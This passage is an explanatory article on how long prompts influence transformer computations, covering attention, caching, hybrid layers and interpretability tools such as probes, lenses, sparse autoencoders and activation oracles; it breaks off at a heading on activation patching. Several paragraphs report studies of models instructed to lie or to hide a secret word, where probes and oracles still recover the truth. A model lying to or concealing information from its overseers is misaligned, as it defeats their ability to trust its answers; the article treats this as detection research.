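# How a long prompt steers a language model's internal computation, and how far its effects can be traced layer by layer

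## How can earlier text in a prompt change what happens later in the model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, adds one to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The prompt may contain instructions, documents, worked examples and an earlier conversation, and many models released in 2026 accept prompts of about a million word fragments. An instruction on the first page can change an answer that comes hundreds of pages later. The model's trained weights stay fixed throughout, so the instruction can affect the answer only through the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, try to trace this influence from the prompt to the answer. The model's architecture determines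 which routes it can take.

### The parts of a layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position, and the context is all the tokens before the one the model is about to produce. The model holds a list of numbers for each position, often several thousand, and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. The list at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

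Each layer adds its output to this list instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running sum at one position the residual stream, a term that *Information Flow Routes* (2024) credits to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Before the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, multiplying it by one fixed matrix gives a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, as the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains.

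A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the state at each position on its own. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, write the update in two steps. With layers numbered from 1 and a rescaling step left out, it reads:

$$m_\ell(t) = h_{\ell-1}(t) + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1}(1),\dots,h_{\ell-1}(t)\big)$$

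$$h_\ell(t) = m_\ell(t) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(m_\ell(t)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell(t)$ is the intermediate sum between the two parts. The starting state $h_0(t)$ is the list of numbers the model looks up for the token at $t$. In many recent models, a router picks a few small MLPs out of hundreds for each token, but each chosen MLP still works on a single position.

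The attention part consists of many heads that run side by side. A head multiplies each hidden state by trained matrices to get three shorter lists: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to $t$, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values:

$$w(t,s) = \frac{e^{\,q(t)\cdot k(s)/\sqrt{n}}}{\sum_{r\le t} e^{\,q(t)\cdot k(r)/\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad o(t) = \sum_{s\le t} w(t,s)\,v(s)$$

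The number $n$ is the length of a query, and $o(t)$ is the head's output, which goes through one more matrix multiplication before entering the residual stream. The formula for the weights is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights for each query sum to one. More weight on one token therefore leaves less for the others. Queries and keys determine how much one position copies from another, and values determine what it copies.

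### What appended and prepended text can change

The model is causal because both sums run only over positions up to $t$. Appending text to a prompt therefore leaves the hidden states at all earlier positions unchanged, at every layer. The starting state $h_0(t)$ depends only on the token at $t$, so it stays the same at every old position. If the states at all old positions are unchanged after layer $\ell-1$, they are also unchanged after layer $\ell$, because the equations for those positions don't include any new ones. Applying this step to each layer in turn extends the result to the whole model.

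Prepended text can change the state at any old position. From layer 1 onwards, the new tokens enter the attention sums for every old position. They add their own values and enlarge the softmax denominator, which reduces the weight on every other token. Any resulting differences feed into the layers above.

The order of a prompt therefore matters. A question placed before a report can affect the model's states throughout the report, while a question placed after it can affect only the states from the question onwards. Likewise, in the phrase "Marie Curie's birthplace's mayor", the state at "Curie" cannot depend on the word "birthplace" that follows it, so the model has to look up the right fact at a later position.

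The equality is exact in theory, but on real hardware rounding can vary with how a server groups its work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with downloadable weights, describes routines that keep results identical to the last bit between training and use. Researchers can also use the equality to test their set-up. After a sentence is appended, tiny differences at earlier positions are rounding noise, while large ones point to a mistake, such as letting the new text change how the last word of the old text splits into tokens.

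### Why the model can store its keys and values

A later position uses information from an earlier one only through the earlier one's keys and values. Appended text cannot change these, so the model can compute them once and store them in a KV cache. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) distinguishes prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, from decode, when it produces one token at a time and reuses the cached keys and values. Without the cache, the model would have to run the entire text through all its layers again for each new token.

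When two prompts begin with the same text, servers reuse the cache for that beginning across requests, and DeepSeek's systems keep some of it on disk for this purpose. Editing the first token invalidates the whole cache.

In a standard transformer, the prompt can affect a new token only through the cached keys and values and through the token the model has just produced, so a researcher tracing the influence of page one on page three hundred has to look there.

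### Information arrives staggered by depth

A head in layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values from $h_{\ell-1}$, the states one layer below. A later position can therefore read what an earlier position has computed by layer $k$ only at layer $k+1$ or above. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, points out that this looks odd during generation. When the model starts on a new token, the finished results for all earlier tokens are already in memory, but the first layer can read only keys and values computed from each earlier token in isolation. Higher layers can read richer results, and the richest become readable only near the top, where few layers remain to process them further.

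The rule exists because it lets a model process all positions of a training text at once, one layer at a time. If layer 1 at one position needed the output of layer 30 at the position before, the model would have to process the positions in order. Nostalgebraist stresses that the model carries out the same computation whether it processes positions in parallel or one by one, so what it learns in the first case holds in the second.

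The model uses a position's last-layer state only to compute the logits from which it picks a token, and later positions never read that state. The chosen token then joins the context and is processed from the first layer up. Generated text therefore carries information from the last layer back to the first, but not much of it, since a single token replaces a list of thousands of numbers.

### A toy model with three layers

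A simple arithmetic example shows both rules. Each hidden state is a single number, there is no MLP, and each layer sets every position to the sum of the previous layer's numbers at that position and all earlier ones. (Real attention takes weighted averages, with weights that depend on the text.) Position 1 starts at 1 and the others start at 0.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 (appended) |
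|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Adding the fourth column leaves the first three unchanged, but prepending a token that starts with a 1 changes the final numbers at the three original positions from 1, 3 and 6 to 4, 9 and 16. The staggering is visible in the bottom row, where position 3 gets 6 by adding 1, 2 and 3 from the row above, without using the final 3 at position 2.

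The 6 is also the number of routes by which the starting 1 can get from position 1 to position 3. It can jump two places at once in layer 1, in layer 2 or in layer 3. Or it can stop at position 2 on the way, taking one step in layers 1 and 2, in layers 1 and 3, or in layers 2 and 3. In general, each of $L$ layers moves the information forward by zero or more positions, and the moves must add up to the distance $d$. The number of ways to do this is

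$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

which gives 6 for $d=2$ and $L=3$. For a distance of 1,000 tokens and 30 layers it gives about $10^{56}$. The formula counts routes by position alone. If each toy layer had two heads and every jump could use either, the six routes would become 18, and real layers have dozens of heads.

### What the number of routes means for tracing

The count gives the number of open routes but doesn't measure how much each one carries. Most routes in a trained model presumably carry almost nothing. Still, we can use the count to rule out some tempting shortcuts.

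How strongly the last token attends to a passage is an unreliable measure of the passage's influence, partly because information can also reach the last token through the tokens in between. In the toy model, forbidding position 3 to read position 1 in every layer lowers the final number only from 6 to 3. Half of the effect survives because position 2 has already copied information from position 1, and position 3 can still read position 2. At a distance of 1,000 tokens and with 30 layers, only 30 of the $10^{56}$ routes go from the earlier token to the last one in a single jump. A small attention weight is therefore weak evidence that a passage had no effect. Even when a large weight shows that a head copied something from the passage, later layers may not use it.

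Listing every route is impossible, but it may still be possible to add up their effects one layer at a time, which is how the toy table reached 6. For 1,000 tokens and 30 layers, this involves about 15 million links between pairs of positions, which is manageable. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this approach for attribution graphs, which are maps of the internal influences behind one answer. The number of paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two points, so they put a checkpoint at every layer and trace only the links between neighbouring layers. The drawbacks are that the links that run through MLPs are no longer linear and that an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt.

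Adding up effects link by link also requires each link to have a fixed strength, but attention weights change with the text. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose holding the attention weights, and the corresponding selections inside the MLPs, at their values from one run. This turns the model into a fixed graph whose paths researchers can name and compare. The graph can show what flowed from a passage to the answer, but not why the heads attended where they did, and part of a prompt's influence may come from changing where they attend.

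### How scores come to depend on distance

In the equations above, a score depends on what a query and a key contain, and the distance between them does not enter. Most models add it with rotary position encoding. The method treats the numbers in a query or key as pairs, pictures each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take a pair that turns by $\theta$ per position, with the query arrow at angle $a$ and the key arrow at angle $b$ before turning. Its contribution to the score is

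$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(a-b+\theta\,(t-s)\big)$$

so the two positions matter only through their distance $t-s$. Other pairs turn faster or slower, and the full score is a sum of such waves. Hu, Luo and colleagues prove that for a given query and key it stays within fixed bounds at any distance. A distant token can in principle score as high as a near one.

The encoding also makes prompts easier to compare. Adding text at the beginning shifts all the old tokens by the same amount and keeps the distances between them the same, so any change in their states comes from the content of the new text. Older models such as GPT-2 add a vector for each token's position before the first layer, so the shift alone would change the states.

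Rotary encoding can fail on texts longer than those used in training. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 345 million parameters on contexts of about 8,000 tokens, then tested whether they could find one item planted in a text. A model with rotary encoding and ordinary attention found it in 100% of cases at the training length and in none at twice that length. They propose that the slowest pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. Rescaling the angles without retraining raised accuracy to 99% at twice the training length and to 44% at sixteen times. This supports their explanation, but the rescaling method also sharpens the attention weights, which may account for part of the recovery.

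### Sliding-window, sparse and linear layers

The layers described so far use full attention, which lets each position read the whole context but requires a large cache. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 256 kibibytes of cache per token for IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, which uses full attention in all 64 layers. At its maximum context of 131,072 tokens, that comes to about 34 gigabytes per prompt. Many developers have therefore replaced most full-attention layers with kinds that use less memory. These all keep the model causal, so appending text still doesn't change earlier states, but they differ in the routes through which earlier text can affect later positions.

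A sliding-window layer lets each position read only the most recent tokens, 128 in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. Information can travel further by moving up to one window per layer, so the model's 39 sliding-window layers could together carry it about 5,000 tokens. Information from further back has to pass through at least one of the nine full-attention layers. In practice, the chain of windows seems to reach less far. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that reconstructing windowed keys and values exactly requires rerunning as many tokens as the window length times the number of layers, but rerunning just one window's worth caused only negligible loss of performance. However, the DeepSeek model has a long-range branch in nearly every layer, and chains of local steps may matter more in models with fewer such branches.

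A sparse attention layer can draw on any earlier token, but it uses only a selection of them for each new token. In the most common version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small module called the indexer scores all earlier positions, and attention uses only the highest-scoring ones. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the report on a model for text and images, gives a selection size of 2,048, or about one token in 500 for a context of a million. The tokens left out get a weight of exactly zero. An earlier passage can therefore affect the layer's output through the values attention copies from it, or by pushing another passage out of the selection.

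*DeepSeek-V4* adds compression. Some of its layers merge the keys and values of each short block of tokens into one entry, then read only selected entries. Other layers merge much longer blocks and read all the entries. Tracing an effect back through a compressed entry can identify the block it came from, but not the individual token. Each position reads only the blocks before its own, which keeps the model causal. A sliding window supplies the latest tokens uncompressed.

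A linear-attention layer gives up the cache altogether. It keeps a table of numbers $S$ of fixed size and updates it with every token. *SWGDN* (2026) gives the rule for a widely used version, Gated DeltaNet:

$$\hat v_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\,k_t, \qquad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \hat v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks the table's old contents. The shrunken table returns the list $\hat v_t$ for the new key, and the layer writes in the difference between the new value $v_t$ and $\hat v_t$, scaled by $\beta_t$. Kimi Delta Attention, a later variant, gives each coordinate of the key its own rate of shrinking. These layers have no attention weights to inspect, and a later token cannot read an earlier one directly. Information from an early token must persist through every update in between, and a later token with a similar key can overwrite it. After 1,000 tokens, shrinking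 alone leaves 37% of what a token wrote if $\alpha_t$ is fixed at 0.999, and about 0.004% if it is fixed at 0.99.

Most models with linear layers therefore include some layers of another kind. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a common ratio of three linear layers to one full-attention layer, where each token has direct access to all preceding tokens. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, cite earlier work in which retrieval depended mainly on the full-attention layers. In their own comparisons, on models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters, removing position encoding from those layers improved results on long contexts. They checked their key conclusions on a 3-billion-parameter model. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026 similarly uses rotary position encoding in its sliding-window layers and no position encoding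 in its full-attention layers.

The layer counts below come from Raschka's gallery and cover models with downloadable weights, all released in 2026.

| Model | Full attention | Sliding window only | Sparse or compressed | Linear or recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B (IBM, April) | 64 | – | – | – |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi, April) | 9 | 39 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April) | – | 2 | 41 | – |
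| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, June) | 12 | – | – | 48 |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | 3 | – | 57 | – |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab, July) | 11 | 55 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July) | 24 | – | – | 69 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba, August) | 16 | – | – | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | – | 2 | 38 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, November) | – | – | 24 | 69 |

The mixed designs predate 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, as alternating between full and sliding-window layers. Of the 101 models counted in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 27 combine local and global layers in this way, 22 use linear or other recurrent layers, and 10 use sparse or compressed attention. The table gives a quick estimate of how many layers can carry information directly from a distant passage. In Inkling, 11 of the 66 layers can do so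 across 100,000 tokens.

Some recent designs also depart from the rules set out earlier. Marin's base model, released in November 2026, mixes neighbouring positions through short convolutions, which are weighted sums over four adjacent tokens and lie partly outside attention. GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so the route formula must count 106 steps for its 78 layers. The largest departure is in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. In the upper 20 of its 40 layers, the long-range keys and values all come from the state after layer 20, whereas a standard transformer would use the layer just below. An earlier token's upper-half computations can therefore reach later tokens only through the sliding window. The design lets most prompt tokens skip the upper half during prefill, so those tokens have no upper-layer states for researchers to read.

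## How can researchers read the model's state at each layer?

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can save the hidden state at every position after every layer. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, in a model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per state, that is 3 billion unlabeled numbers. Researchers can turn them into a yes-or-no label, a list of words, a geometric measure, a set of features or a paragraph of prose. Because these methods don't change the model's run, researchers can use them to find information in a state but not to establish that the model uses it. Establishing that requires an intervention, such as replacing the state with one from another run.

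### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a hidden state. To build one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, runs the model on them and saves the states at one layer. A linear probe then computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_\ell + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the list of weights $w$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The researcher checks the probe on new texts, then fits another for the next layer. Plotting accuracy against depth shows where the property becomes readable.

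Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, fitted such probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to lie. True and false statements became easy to separate in the early and middle layers under both instructions. Researchers could therefore still read what was true from those layers in runs that ended in a false answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. The probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. A flexible probe may also fit noise. To check for this, researchers give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe on them. The gap between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random ones is the probe's selectivity.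 A probe that reaches 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the state encodes the property.

Even a selective probe may detect leftover information that no later layer uses. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the model may store it in a form that a linear probe can't extract. A probe also works on new prompts only if the model still represents the property along the same direction, and that direction can reverse during a conversation.

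### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe tests for one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. A lens produces a ranked list of words instead. Nostalgebraist introduced the first one, the logit lens, in 2020. It takes the output matrix $W_U$, which normally turns the last layer's state into logits, and applies it to an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\,h_\ell$$

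Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer.

The method assumes that a middle layer stores information in the same format as the last one. This is reasonable near the end of the stack, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but it becomes less so further down. The tuned lens tries to correct the mismatch by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant list $b_\ell$ for each layer:

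$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U\,(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens is trained so that its probabilities at each layer match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This rewards predicting the final answer from early hints, so the lens can miss intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers renumbered from 0 to 100 by depth. The model had to identify Mars to reach the answer, "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens found both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

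In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect. The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens at these layers because of the bias term $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. Its better predictions there are therefore not evidence of what the prompt added to the state.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The same paper, which an Anthropic team published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. The team derived the lens's map from how a layer's state affects later states, rather than training a map to match the model's output.

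Suppose that a researcher nudges the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at position $t$ and at later positions. For very small nudges, the shift is proportional to the nudge. A table of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions: each entry is the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. Standard software can calculate these derivatives without actually nudging anything. The lens uses their average:

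$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right]$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts from a mix of texts like the model's training data, over all positions $t$ in each prompt, and over the current and all later positions $t'$. (For Sonnet 4.5, the team used the second-to-last layer as the end point, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) To read a state, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$, rescales the result and applies the output matrix:

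$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The formula gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that such a state tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, the formula is the same as the logit lens.

The averaging matters because a derivative from a single prompt reflects both the concept that a state carries and how the model uses that concept in that prompt. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and partway through the layers the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In this prompt, a push towards "spider" would presumably raise the logit of "8". In a story, the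 same push might raise "web" or "bite". Averaging over many texts dilutes these particular uses, while the general tendency to produce the word "spider" remains.

In the team's tests, the Jacobian lens beat both older lenses with as few as ten prompts, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains. The tests used six sets of prompts that required the model to compute a known intermediate concept found in neither the input nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so agreement with the model's output is a poor way to choose a lens for finding intermediate steps.

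### What the Jacobian lens shows by depth

In one of the team's examples, the prompt is "Count to five and introspect deeply", and Sonnet 4.5 only counts to five. In the lens readout, the words "halfway" and "done" track the count, although the model never writes them. Words such as "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top until the last few layers, where the next token of the count replaces them.

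The readouts change with depth in a similar way on other texts. In roughly the first third of the model, they are noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92 on the 0–100 scale, they contain abstract concepts, and the top-ranked word often stays the same from one position to the next. After that, they increasingly match the token the model is about to produce.

The noise in the first third could mean that those layers hold no concepts the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read them. To test this without the lens, the team took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's starting state with a mixture of the states for two countries. As they varied the proportions, the states in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. From around layer 38, the state stayed near one country until the mixture reached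 some threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. So something in the model does change at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful, but the earlier layers could still hold concepts that the lens misses.

The lens can also show the effect of earlier text on later states. In one comparison, Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after two different questions. The first asked for a prediction of the next word, and the second asked for that word's part of speech. The model answered the first question with an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readouts over the passage. After the second question, such words appeared at three positions. The passage was identical, so the difference must come from the question. The comparison doesn't show whether the model took its answer from those three positions.

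### Where the Jacobian lens falls short

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't directly identify a concept that takes several tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". The list of words also has no grammar, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader has to guess how they are related. At some positions the top words make no sense, and the team doesn't know why.

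The lens does not capture most of a state. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's directions are active above chance, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the states. When the team altered states, changing this small part affected which concept the model named far more than changing the rest. But much ordinary text processing hardly depends on it. For example, the model still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish after the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the lens's directions. A concept's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it has no influence.

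Another problem is that the lens was fitted on 1,000 texts of only 128 tokens each, so its accuracy on long prompts is an assumption. No derivative in the average spans more than 127 positions, and none comes from a state with thousands of tokens before it. The lens still seems to work to some extent at the ends of long coding-agent transcripts, where words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more common in its readouts after the team trained a model to reflect on honesty. Refitting the lens on longer texts would test its accuracy directly.

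### Distance, dimension and curvature

Geometric measures summarise how states lie relative to one another, without translating them into words. This summary is often enough to detect that added context has changed something.

The simplest is the distance between two states, the length of the difference between them. Researchers also use cosine similarity, which ignores length and compares direction only:

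$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular lists and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. Two lists that point the same way can still be some distance apart. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, but the distance between them is 5.

At each layer, Yang and colleagues subtracted the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones, once with the instruction to be honest and once with the instruction to lie. They then compared the two resulting directions using cosine similarity. The directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite in the later ones. A late-layer probe fitted on honest runs would thus tend to label true statements false and false ones true when the model lies. The direction also rotated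 when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint, so the effect isn't specific to lying. It is unclear whether the rotation itself changes the answer. Transferring the output of a few attention heads from lying runs to honest ones changed both the answers and the rotation, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the two have a common cause.

Effective dimension measures how many independent directions a set of states varies along. If one direction accounts for 90% of the variance, a second for 9% and a third for 1%, one dimension captures 90% and two capture 99%. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated a related quantity at fixed positions across many texts. It rose steadily with position in both models they studied, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics didn't change over time. States late in a text therefore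 vary along more directions than early ones. We can't tell from this measurement alone what the extra dimensions contain or whether they affect the output.

Curvature treats the states at successive positions as points along a path. A common version takes the angle between each step and the next:

$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{(h_{t+1}-h_t)\cdot(h_t-h_{t-1})}{|h_{t+1}-h_t|\,|h_t-h_{t-1}|}$$

Small angles mean a nearly straight path, which makes the next state easier to predict from the previous ones. Tortuosity compares the local turns with the overall course. The simplest version divides the length of the path by the distance between its ends, so a walk of 3 kilometres east and then 4 north has a tortuosity of 7/5, or 1.4. A path can become straighter because the model has recognised a pattern or because the text has become repetitive, so researchers need matched texts to distinguish the two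 causes.

All these measures weight each direction in proportion to how far the states move along it. But later layers may be unaffected by movement along the direction where the states move most, and respond to movement along one where they hardly move.

### Sparse features and change over the sequence

A sparse autoencoder breaks a state down into parts that people can label. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are numbers in a state, and describes each state as a sum of a few of them. With $D$ for the dictionary and $z_t$ for the strengths of its directions at position $t$, training minimises

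$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert h_t - D z_t\rVert^2 + \lambda\,R(z_t)\Big)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. A person or another model then labels each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The output is a short list of active directions for each position. Researchers don't have to choose the properties in advance, but the labels are interpretations and part of each state stays unexplained. In tests by Lubana and colleagues on web text, the best ordinary autoencoder captured 79% of the variance.

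Their main objection is to the sum over positions. Scoring each position separately amounts to assuming that the features at one position are independent of those at every other, and that the number of active features follows the same distribution at the beginning of a text and at the end. The states they measured fit neither assumption. The dimension of the states grows with position, and a combination of the 500 preceding states can reproduce up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

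The mismatch can distort comparisons between short and long contexts. Suppose an autoencoder is limited to 50 features per position, but the states at some point in the text vary along 60 directions. Lubana and colleagues prove that an accurate autoencoder must then use different sets of features for some states that lie close together. A researcher could therefore see features switch on and off as the prompt grows, even though the model's state has barely changed.

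Temporal Feature Analysis splits each state into a predictable part and a novel part. A small attention mechanism, separate from the model's own, builds the predictable part from the preceding states, and a sparse autoencoder encodes the remainder, which is the novel part. Only the novel part has to be sparse and independent from one position to the next, so the predictable part can keep information that accumulates over the text.

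The method was trained on states from a billion tokens in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and reconstructed states about as well as ordinary autoencoders. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its predictable part scored 0.75 against the slowly changing component of the states, while ordinary features scored 0.35 to 0.37. It also did better than ordinary features on 50 synthetic stories made up of distinct events, where its predictable part was much more similar within an event than between events. In the sentence "The old man the boat", it related the words correctly, with "man" as the verb, while ordinary features matched the misleading first reading, in which "man" is a noun.

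Lubana and colleagues concede that the novel parts may not be independent over time either. On its own, the predictable part explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the novel part. A state can also be predictable from earlier states without being copied from them. Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, so their states would resemble each other even if the model had worked out the topic afresh at each position.

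### Training a model to describe the states

Language models can also describe hidden states in sentences. The earliest such method, Patchscopes, needs no training. A researcher gives the model a prompt with a copying pattern, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the state at the question mark with one from another run. The model then continues with words for whatever that state represents. Barez and colleagues point out that an ordinary model has never processed a transplanted state before, which can distort the description.

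Training a model on pairs of questions and answers about states reduces this problem. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models, called oracles, on a wide range of these tasks and found that more variety improved results on new ones. In one demonstration, another model had been trained to play a game in which it hinted at the word "tree" without using it. The oracle's answers about that model's states identified both the game and the secret word.

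An oracle's answer may be made up or too vague to check. The oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the state and answer from that, which adds little for a researcher who already has the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests for these problems. One test gives the oracle states from identical tokens that followed different earlier texts, and checks whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. This comes close to testing whether the oracle can detect the influence of context.

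Their main improvements were better training questions and states from five neighbouring layers instead of one. The resulting oracle scored 84.6% on avoiding false details, but this is an average over four rescaled tests, not the share of its statements that are true. On a secret-word task, answers based on a single position were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but discarded four in five cases.

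The number of positions the oracle reads also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to revise its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last position alone and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 positions to match a model that just read the text. Oracles trained for narrow tasks equalled linear probes but never clearly beat them, so a probe, which takes less compute, remains the better choice for a question with known labels.

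A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to read. The first, the verbalizer, turns a state $h$ into a text $z$. The second, the reconstructor, has to recover the state from that text alone. Training reduces the error

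$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{Reconstructor}(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructions from the paper's autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the model's state, on a scale where always guessing the average state would score 0% and a perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its earlier style. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet to complete. The description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". When they changed the description to a mouse and added the corresponding difference to the state, the rhyme changed in about half the attempts. The original description also quoted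 the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines how common such errors are. It reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 and adds an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The experiment compares two autoencoders, one that started from normal summaries and one that started from deliberately false ones. Another model then checked the claims in their descriptions against the text.

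| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 64% on themes, 28% on names and other entities, 24% on details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal start | 70% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 68% | 0.7% |

The two Qwen rows show that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In the normal case, training for reconstruction lowered the share of fitting claims from 21% to 7.6%, possibly because the descriptions nearly always quote the last token correctly and this is enough to recover much of the state. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token still explained 67% of the variance. The much better rates for Opus 4.6 suggest that larger models or more training data help, but the experiment didn't test this.

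These error rates cover claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's internal reasoning may be wrong just as often and are much harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes instead of details and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

The computation required limits how much of a long prompt the method can cover. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each state. At 200 tokens per state, describing every state at one layer of a 50,000-token prompt would take 10 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also train each autoencoder on a single layer in the middle or upper part of the model, so following a state through every layer would require a separate autoencoder for each.

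## How can an effect be traced through the layers to part of the prompt?

Deleting a passage from a prompt shows whether it affects the answer, but not which positions and layers carry the effect. To find those, researchers change something inside the model while it runs and check whether the answer changes. They can test one change at a time, or estimate the effects of many changes at once and combine the results into a map.

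### Activation patching between two prompts

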